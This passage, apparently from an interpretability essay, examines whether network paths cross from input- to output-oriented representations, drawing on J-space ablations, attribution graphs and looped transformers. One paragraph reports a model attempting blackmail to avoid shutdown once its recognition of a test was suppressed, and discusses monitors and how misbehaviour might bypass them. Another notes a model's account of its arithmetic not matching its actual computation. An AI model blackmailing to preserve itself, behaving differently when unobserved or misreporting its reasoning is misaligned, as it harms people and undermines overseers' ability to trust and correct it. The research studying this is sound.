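Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space content on fourteen tasks. At each position, over a band of layers, they deleted the vector's components along the ten most active word directions. They spared any word among the ten most likely next tokens, to disrupt the model's reasoning without preventing it from saying its answer.

| Almost unaffected, even by the heaviest removal | Fell well below a smaller intact model, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
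|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Reasoning in several steps (near zero) |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Extracting an answer from a passage | Summarising |
| Classifying sentiment | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Answering factual questions without options |
| | Writing sonnets |
| | Decoding a simple cipher |

School mathematics survived much better when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

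In this experiment, the researchers deleted at most ten of the about 25 J-space directions that are typically active, and they deliberately kept the directions closest to the output. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, overstates this when it says the J-space was deleted entirely. The experiment shows that the model can do the tasks in the left column without the strongest *unspoken* words in the middle layers, but not that it can do them without output-oriented representations.

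Paths through the heads that carry J-space content from one position to another can seem hardly useful on ordinary text but matter much more on another task. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that carried this content best. On ordinary text, the model's top prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off randomly chosen heads. But when the model had to report a concept that the researchers had inserted into its activity, its success rate fell from 54% to 9%.

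A more worrying result for monitoring comes from a staged scenario that gives Sonnet 4.5 a reason to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The model attempted no blackmail in 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. A monitor that reads the workspace could have detected, before the model wrote anything, that it recognised the test. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does.

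### A workspace is not a transition

Some useful paths bypass the workspace, but this doesn't refute the every-path claim, because they could cross over elsewhere. The path that controls line breaks, for example, could change from "the line has 46 characters" to "start a new line" outside the J-space. Nor do paths through the workspace confirm the claim, since a representation there can be both input-oriented and output-oriented, like Millikan's two-sided signals. "Spanish" describes the passage, and it is also a word the model is disposed to produce, since the lens selects directions by their effects on the output. The evidence does count against one version of the common-place claim, in which every useful path crosses over inside a single shared workspace.

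Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, welcome the findings but list important differences from the brain. Three of their points affect the search for a transition.

In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache wrote that the first draft hadn't demonstrated such all-or-nothing entry. Gurnee and colleagues later added an experiment with mixed countries, which partly addresses this gap. Sudden entry would give the workspace a sharp lower boundary, but that boundary wouldn't separate input from output.

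They also point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own, whereas their theory predicts specialised workspace neurons. The J-space's directions are spread over the same units that carry everything else, so a test of paths through it has to treat directions rather than neurons as nodes.

Third, a transformer lacks the loops that sustain the brain's workspace. This makes paths easier to study. Activity passes through each layer once, so the graph of paths has no cycles, although each word the model produces becomes part of its next input.

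Dehaene and Naccache also describe an experiment, prompted by their suggestions, that bears more directly on orientation. The model read a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and then had to either name the concept (France) or give a different example of the same kind. Removing the direction for "France" from the later workspace layers, at depths of about 75% to 92%, made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it from the earlier workspace layers, at about 38% to 54%, hardly affected naming, but when asked for a different example, the model said "France" about five times as often. The direction apparently helps the model recognise which word to avoid in the earlier layers, and helps it say that word in the later ones. A lens would show the same word at both depths, so only an intervention could have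 revealed this change towards the output.

### Maps that can find anything

For any exchange of this kind, a researcher must decide which part of a vector stands for a concept. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a researcher with enough freedom in this decision can find almost any structure she looks for.

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher converts the network's internal state to new coordinates with an invertible map (the definition allows any) and assigns some of these coordinates to each of the algorithm's variables. She then runs the network on two inputs, replaces one variable's coordinates in the first run with their values from the second, and checks whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same change.

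The four-bit network, whose output is *a* xor *b*, shows why this test is too permissive. We can rewrite its input as (*a* xor *b*, *b*, *c*, *d*), which is invertible because *a* is the xor of the first two coordinates. If we replace the first coordinate with its value from another run and convert back to the original bits, the network's output always changes to that value. By this test, the network represents its output before it has computed anything. A linear map can't produce this coordinate, so a test limited to linear maps would find the output later in the network.

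The theorem of Sutter and colleagues generalises this to any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even an infinite one, as texts do.
2. Different inputs lead to different states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

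Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that trained language models satisfy the second condition. The theorem covers interventions that insert values some input could have produced.

In practice, the last condition wasn't necessary. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With flexible maps, they aligned a simple algorithm for this task almost perfectly with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. In a small network that checks whether pairs of values match, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first two, while flexible maps worked nearly perfectly in all three. A researcher using linear maps might therefore have placed a transition before the third layer, but flexible maps wouldn't have shown one there.

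The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. Linear maps followed the trained model's actual ability more closely. This may suggest that linear maps are the better choice, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that formally. Researchers looking for the transition must therefore choose the class of maps in advance and test the maps on cases they didn't use for fitting. Otherwise they could place the transition at almost any layer.

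### A test that could fail

The following design is a proposal, not an experiment that anyone has reported. It uses patching to find out whether a path carries something about the input or about the output. The model reads a list that pairs colours with animals, and then has to complete one more pair:

- Text 1: red = dog, blue = cat, green = fox, black = hen; red = (answer: dog)
- Text 2: green = dog, red = cat, blue = hen, black = fox; blue = (answer: hen)

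We take the activity at one node from the run on text 2 and insert it into the run on text 1, along one path only. We can tell what the activity carried by seeing which animal's score rises.

| Animal whose score rises | What the activity carried | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, paired with blue in text 1 | The colour blue | Input-oriented |
| Hen | The answer to text 2 | Output-oriented |
| Fox, third in text 1 | The place of blue in text 2 | Neither |
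| Cat and hen about equally | Both colour and answer | Both |

The paths to test start at the colour after the list. Paths from the listed animals start and end with the same word, so testing them would require having the model answer in another language. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the rules. Researchers decide in advance what counts as a node and how large a share of the total rise one animal needs for a single label, such as two thirds. Patching the whole activity at a node requires no decoder. Where a colour and an answer share one vector, only linear maps may separate them, and these have to work on colours and animals that played no part in fitting them.
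2. Choose paths by their causal effect. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, describes attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches from two forward runs and one backward run. This can nominate candidates, and real path patching should confirm them. The sample should include weak paths as well as strong ones, and researchers should also alter paths in pairs to find backups.
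3. Label every node on each chosen path, using new lists, and repeat the labelling with other thresholds.
4. Run two controls. One is an untrained network of the same design, with paths of the same lengths. The other keeps the trained network but shuffles the targets, so that the animals which count as "input" and "output" are random. If input labels followed by output labels turn up as often in the controls, the method produces the pattern and not the training.

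Each reading of Clancy's claim then has a result that would refute it. On the every-path reading, the design fixes the labels at the two ends of a path, because inserting "blue" at the start favours the cat and inserting the final vector favours the hen. The label must therefore change somewhere along the path, so the claim can fail only if it limits the length of the transition. If the limit is a quarter of a path's nodes, one useful path is enough to refute the claim, provided that nodes labelled "neither" or "both" repeatedly take up more than a quarter of it.

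Two useful paths would be enough to refute the layer version of the common-place reading if their transitions were more than a tenth of the network's depth apart on the same texts, and this result held on new texts.

Testing the different-work reading requires a separate measure of what layers do, such as the effect on later positions that Csordás and colleagues used. Researchers would line up the paths at their transitions and compare the measure before and after. If it changed no more across the transitions than across equally long stretches elsewhere, the reading would be false for that measure.

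Testing a sample of paths would not prove a claim about all of them. If 300 useful paths drawn at random all had short transitions, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of useful paths lack one, for that model and that task. The tests could also show that most nodes on most paths are "neither" or "both". The two labels would then describe the network poorly, and it would make little sense to argue about where the transition lies.

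## Paths that cross more than once

If a path's ends have different labels, it crosses an odd number of times, which could be one, three or more. Clancy expects one main crossing but allows for small extra divides on either side of it. He leaves out networks with loops, where the idea of a single crossing is hardest to defend.

### Why Clancy leaves out loops

A loop is a chain of connections that leads from a node back to itself. When the toy robot runs, everything in the camera's view shifts, so *motion* stays active even after the dog has gone. A wire from *run* back to *motion* would form a loop and could cancel the part of the shift that the robot itself causes. *Motion* would then come both before *run*, because it helps start the wheels, and after it, because *run* changes what *motion* responds to.

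Clancy defines the signifier divide by what comes before and after it. This definition can't work inside a loop, where nothing is strictly before or after anything else, though he doesn't give this as his reason for excluding loops. He also believes that loops allow a network to represent a goal and track progress towards it. To do this, the network would have to represent an output it hasn't produced yet and compare it with what the input currently presents.

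### Micro divides

Clancy's "micro signifier divides" occur where a signal acts as a response to one part of the network and as evidence for another. On the input side, recognising a face can help the network recognise a half-hidden nose. The face signal then resembles a command, because its value comes from its effect on another detector. On the output side, a detector might work like a recogniser but take commands as its evidence. It would become active when "turn left" and "turn right" are both active, and suppress both until one is clearly stronger.

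Whether repeated crossings leave a single main divide depends on what we compare each signal with. Here is one path through a network that greets people.

| Signal | Compared with the whole network's input and output | Compared with the signals next to it |
|---|---|---|
| "There are two eyes" | I | I |
| "There is a face, so expect a nose" | I | O |
| "There is a nose" | I | I |
| "Say hello" | O | O |

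The path crosses once by the first comparison and three times by the second. Clancy uses the second to find micro divides, and the first when he says that the main divide takes precedence. The every-path claim is about the network's own input and output, so the first comparison applies. The main divide still holds in his two examples, because the face signal is still about the picture and the conflict detector is still about which way to turn.

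Clancy's argument also allows a path to cross back by the first comparison. His face example seems to need a loop, because the face detector sends its signal back to the lower features that helped to activate it. A network without loops would need a second nose detector in a later layer. One also turns a loop into a graph without cycles by copying parts of the network in this way.

### Unrolling a loop

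To unroll a loop, we draw a separate copy of the network for each round of computation. If *h*ₜ is the network's internal state after round *t* and *x*ₜ is the input that arrives in that round, then

*h*ₜ = *F*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

A connection that leads backwards in the original drawing now leads from one round to the next. In the robot, the wire from *run* to *motion* becomes a wire from *run* in round 1 to *motion* in round 2. No connection leads to an earlier round, so the new graph has no cycles and the crossing proof applies to it.

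| Node | camera | *motion*₁ | *threat*₁ | *run*₁ | *motion*₂ | *threat*₂ | *run*₂ | wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | I | I | I | O | I | I | O | O |

This path crosses forwards twice and backwards once. With *n* rounds of the same pattern, it would cross forwards *n* times and backwards *n* − 1 times. The proof guarantees only that there is at least one forward crossing between the first input and the last output.

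A loop adds crossings if it turns commands into evidence, but not if it only preserves a representation of the input. Suppose *threat* feeds itself, so that the robot stays alert for a few rounds after the dog disappears. A path that stays at *threat* for ten rounds and then goes to *run* still crosses once.

The first case is a problem for Clancy's definition even if he excludes loops. The unrolled robot has no loops, but no point on the path in the table has only input-oriented nodes before it and only output-oriented nodes after it. He could call the last crossing the main divide, but *run*₁ comes before that crossing and has already turned the wheels.

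Unrolling also means that each label applies to only one copy of a neuron, so the same neuron, with the same weights, could be input-oriented in an early round and output-oriented in a late one.

### When output becomes input

When a language model writes text, a program adds each chosen token to the text and runs the network again. The network is therefore part of a loop, although it has no loop inside it. We can unroll this process by drawing one copy of the network for each new token.

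Some paths run through tokens that the model has written, each of which is the output of one pass and an input to the next. If we draw each token as two nodes, one for the token as written and one for the token as read, the path crosses forwards at least once in every pass and backwards between passes. The backward crossing happens in the program that copies the token unchanged from output to input.

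This is a real feature of the process, because when the program picks tokens at random, the network's earlier states don't determine which one it will pick. The network gets that information only by reading the token, just as it reads a word that a person typed.

Other paths bypass the written tokens, because attention heads can read the vectors at earlier positions directly. Each such step leads to a later layer, so in a model with 80 layers, these paths can pass through at most 80, however long the text is. In the same model, a path through the first 99 written tokens can pass through 8,000 layers before the model produces the hundredth.

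Written reasoning uses these longer paths. A model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas might first write "Texas". One pass outputs that word, and later passes use it as input to produce "Austin", so a path through the word crosses from input-oriented to output-oriented representations at least twice.

The written steps may still not describe the paths that led to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. One group of paths estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. In another case, the model worked partly backwards, from a target answer to an intermediate value that would lead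 to it, although its written steps ran from the evidence to the answer.

### Tracing a two-step question

Lindsey and colleagues traced these paths with attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. To build one, they trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward parts, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They ran it on the prompt, kept the original model's attention patterns fixed, and added error nodes for what the replacement did not reproduce. They then removed the nodes and connections that contributed little, and grouped related features by hand.

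An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it only provides hypotheses about how the original model works. Lindsey and colleagues tested these hypotheses by suppressing or adding features in the original model. They got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph contained these paths, among others.

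| Path | Where it crosses |
|---|---|
| "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin" → output | Between "Texas" and "say Austin" |
| "capital" → "say a capital" → "say Austin" → output | At "say a capital" |
| "Dallas" → "Austin" features → output | Between "Dallas" and the "Austin" features |

The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a measure that compares activity with words would classify the "Texas" representation as neither input-oriented nor output-oriented. If we instead compare the lengths of descriptions, "Texas" is mainly input-oriented. "The text mentions a place in Texas" is short, while a description of its effect on the answer would be longer, because the effect depends on whether the question is about the capital, the governor or something else. "Say Austin" is output-oriented. "Say a capital" is arguably both, because "the text asks for a capital" and "the next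 word is a capital" describe it equally well.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

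The replacement shows that the path through "Texas" can override the shortcut from "Dallas". It doesn't show how much each normally contributes, because these experiments suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value. The method also holds the activity before a chosen layer at its altered values, so some of the predicted effects on features before that layer are guaranteed. Effects on the model's answer are better evidence, as Lindsey and colleagues say.

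By these labels, each path in the table crosses once, at different places. But people labelled the features "Texas" or "say Texas" after looking at them, so the distinction that the crossing is supposed to reveal is partly built into the labels. Lindsey and colleagues did finalize the labels before measuring the effects of their interventions.

### Features with two roles

In another graph, a feature's label depended on the path. The model correctly completed "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Features for "4 + 5" promoted the output "9" along one path, and along another they fed later features that used 9 as an intermediate result for the multiplication. Features that represented the type of expression helped determine which role prevailed.

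Several of the other features that Lindsey and colleagues describe resemble Clancy's micro divides. Some late features respond when the model is about to produce a likely word, such as "Austin", and make that word less likely, much like Clancy's detector for conflicting commands. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence.

On the input side, the closest match comes from prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in different languages. Features for "opposite" work partly by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, so they affect what evidence reaches another part of the network, as the face signal does in Clancy's example. Attribution graphs are badly suited to finding such signals because they treat attention patterns as fixed. A graph in which every path crosses once could therefore have left out some of the paths most likely to cross more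 than once.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

At the line break, "rabbit" is neither a word in the prompt nor the next word, which is "His". It is output-oriented if the output is the whole line, since "the line will end in *rabbit*" describes it well, but not in any direct sense if the output is only the next token. "Habit" is harder to label because it is a possible ending that the line doesn't use.

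Several interventions support the view that the model uses these features as a plan:

- Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led the model to write a line that ended in "habit".
- Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.
- They added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the word they had added.

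The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack features for some words.

The plan also affected the words before the rhyme. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording to suit "habit". In this part of the computation, the planned word is evidence for choosing the next word, because the model needs a word that can lead to the rhyme. The model produces "rabbit" in response to the first line and then uses it as a premise for the second, so it is a good example of a micro divide.

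The number of crossings again depends on the path. One path goes from "it" to the planned word, then through attention to the features that promote "rabbit" at the end of the line. It may cross just once, long before the model writes "rabbit". Another path goes from the planned word to "like", which the model writes and then reads before writing "rabbit". That path crosses forwards at least twice.

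### Feeding late activity back into early layers

A model can fail to answer a two-step question even when it can recall each fact separately. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. They made 82,020 of these prompts and tested six models with 32 to 80 layers. For each model, they removed prompts that it could answer without the song's name or without the words "the performer of".

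The researchers identified the person a vector represented by inserting it into a different prompt that led the model to name and describe that person. When the models answered correctly, the researchers could decode Lennon, or the corresponding person in other questions, at the end of the song's name in 46% to 75% of cases, and the final answer at the last token in 71% to 86%.

| Model | Layers | Intermediate person or thing first appears, at the end of the first step | Answer first appears, at the last token |
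|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |

These are average layers for correctly answered questions, and they suggest that the models complete the first step before the second. At the last token, however, the intermediate result first appeared later on average than the answer in three of the six models, including LLaMA 2 13B and LLaMA 3 70B. This doesn't show that the steps happened in reverse, because the two averages cover different questions, but it makes a simple sequence at that position harder to infer.

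Biran and colleagues suspected that the models sometimes finish the first step too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second. They tested this on questions that a model got wrong although it could give both facts separately. They recorded a vector in a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This lets the network's early layers process the later vector, like one extra round of a loop at a single position.

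For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. One successful pair was enough for a question to count, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, so these percentages don't measure the accuracy of a usable method. Some of the successes may have come from a disturbance that happened to favour the right answer. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that a practical version would need a way to choose the layers in advance.

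The experiment still shows that early layers can sometimes use what later layers produce. In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at the last token worked best from upper layers into lower ones. This would be hard to explain if upper layers held only instructions for producing the output, in a form that lower layers couldn't use. On the unrolled path, a later layer produces the vector in the first run, and earlier layers process it further in the second.

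Later work fits the two-step account, including the workspace experiments and Lindsey and colleagues' study of the Dallas question, which adds a direct shortcut.

### Transformers that repeat their layers

Some engineers build the loop into the network. A looped transformer runs the same group of layers several times before it produces a token, which adds computation without adding weights. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, four layers that repeat, and two closing layers. With 16 rounds, a path can pass through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers. The repeating part starts from random numbers and receives the output of the opening layers in every round.

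*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) compares Huginn with three other designs. Its main measure is how widely attention heads spread their attention in each layer. In ordinary transformers, this spread changes with depth in a characteristic way.

| Model | What repeats | Pattern across rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro | The whole network | Every round resembles a full pass through an ordinary Llama model |
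| Retrofitted Llama, an ordinary model converted to use loops | The middle layers | The opening and closing stages happen once, and the middle stages repeat |
| Parcae | The middle layers | The stages resemble those of a similar model trained with one round |
| Huginn | The middle layers | The stages repeat, but resemble no known ordinary model |

The spread of attention doesn't show whether a layer is input-oriented or output-oriented. Blayney and colleagues also applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions, which comes closer to showing this. In Ouro's later rounds, accuracy under the lens fell in the early layers and recovered towards the end of the round. Each of these rounds therefore seems to turn a state close to expressing the answer into something else and then back. This is the clearest evidence in any of these models that a path crosses repeatedly, but the lens doesn't show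 whether the states in between are input-oriented or neither input-oriented nor output-oriented.

Ouro's design helps explain the pattern. It has no separate closing layers, so its last repeated layer has to prepare the output, and that layer has the same weights in every round. In the retrofitted Llama, separate layers handle the beginning and the end, so a path through it could have one long transition with several rounds of work in the middle.

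In every model except Ouro, each layer's state soon stopped changing from one round to the next, although different layers settled on different states. Once the states stop changing, any label that depends only on the state stops changing too, so a single gradual transition can't extend over the later rounds. Within the repeating layers, the path crosses in every one of those rounds if the layers include both I and O, and in none of them if the layers all have the same label. A label based on effects could still differ between rounds, because a change made early has more time to fade.

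Blayney and colleagues tested the role of stability by training small versions of Parcae in which a number *ρ* sets how much of the old state carries over:

new state = *ρ* × old state + input term + everything else the layers compute

With *ρ* = 0.25, less than half a percent of a state carries over directly after four rounds, while with *ρ* = 1 all of it does. When models trained with at most 16 rounds ran for up to 128, the stages stayed the same and predictions remained about as good at *ρ* = 0.25, but the stages drifted and predictions got worse at *ρ* = 1. Ouro's stages also drifted when it ran for more rounds than it had trained with, so a pattern of crossings measured in the usual range of rounds may not hold outside it.

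### Disagreement about Huginn

Huginn is the hardest of these models to interpret. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed it through 16 rounds on 100 short arithmetic questions, such as (9 + 8) × 2. They decoded the state after each block with the logit lens and with what they call the coda lens, which first passes the state through the model's two closing blocks.

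The two lenses gave nearly opposite results. With the logit lens, the first three repeated blocks often decoded to numbers and the fourth almost never did. On one question, the fourth block's top tokens included "unity" and "friendships". With the coda lens, the same state decoded to "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2", while the first two blocks produced almost no numbers. The path therefore appears to turn away from the output at the end of every round when judged by the logit lens, but towards it when judged by the coda lens.

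The coda lens is better suited to the fourth block because it shows what the model would answer if it stopped after that round. Lu and colleagues suggest that this block's state is unusual because the closing blocks can turn it into an answer and the first repeated block also uses it as input for the next round. The state may therefore be both input-oriented and output-oriented in every round but the last.

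Lu and colleagues also looked for reasoning in steps. They chose 67 questions that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, as in 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked out the 6 first, the 6 should have become likely in earlier rounds than the 7. Both results became more likely together in the first few rounds, with the final result generally ahead. Their order reversed around the sixth round in most examples, and Lu and colleagues leave this reversal for later research.

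Blayney and colleagues found that a linear decoder's accuracy on multiple-choice questions improved greatly over about the first ten rounds and then levelled off. They take this as a sign that Huginn gradually refines its concepts. The two findings are compatible because a representation can improve from round to round without passing through separate steps. Neither study intervened on Huginn's intermediate results, so neither can rule out steps that the decoders missed.

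Extra rounds did little for Huginn on harder problems. When Lu and colleagues told it to answer school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four rounds to 4.9% with 32, and going beyond 32 didn't help. When it could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking, with 64 rounds for each token.
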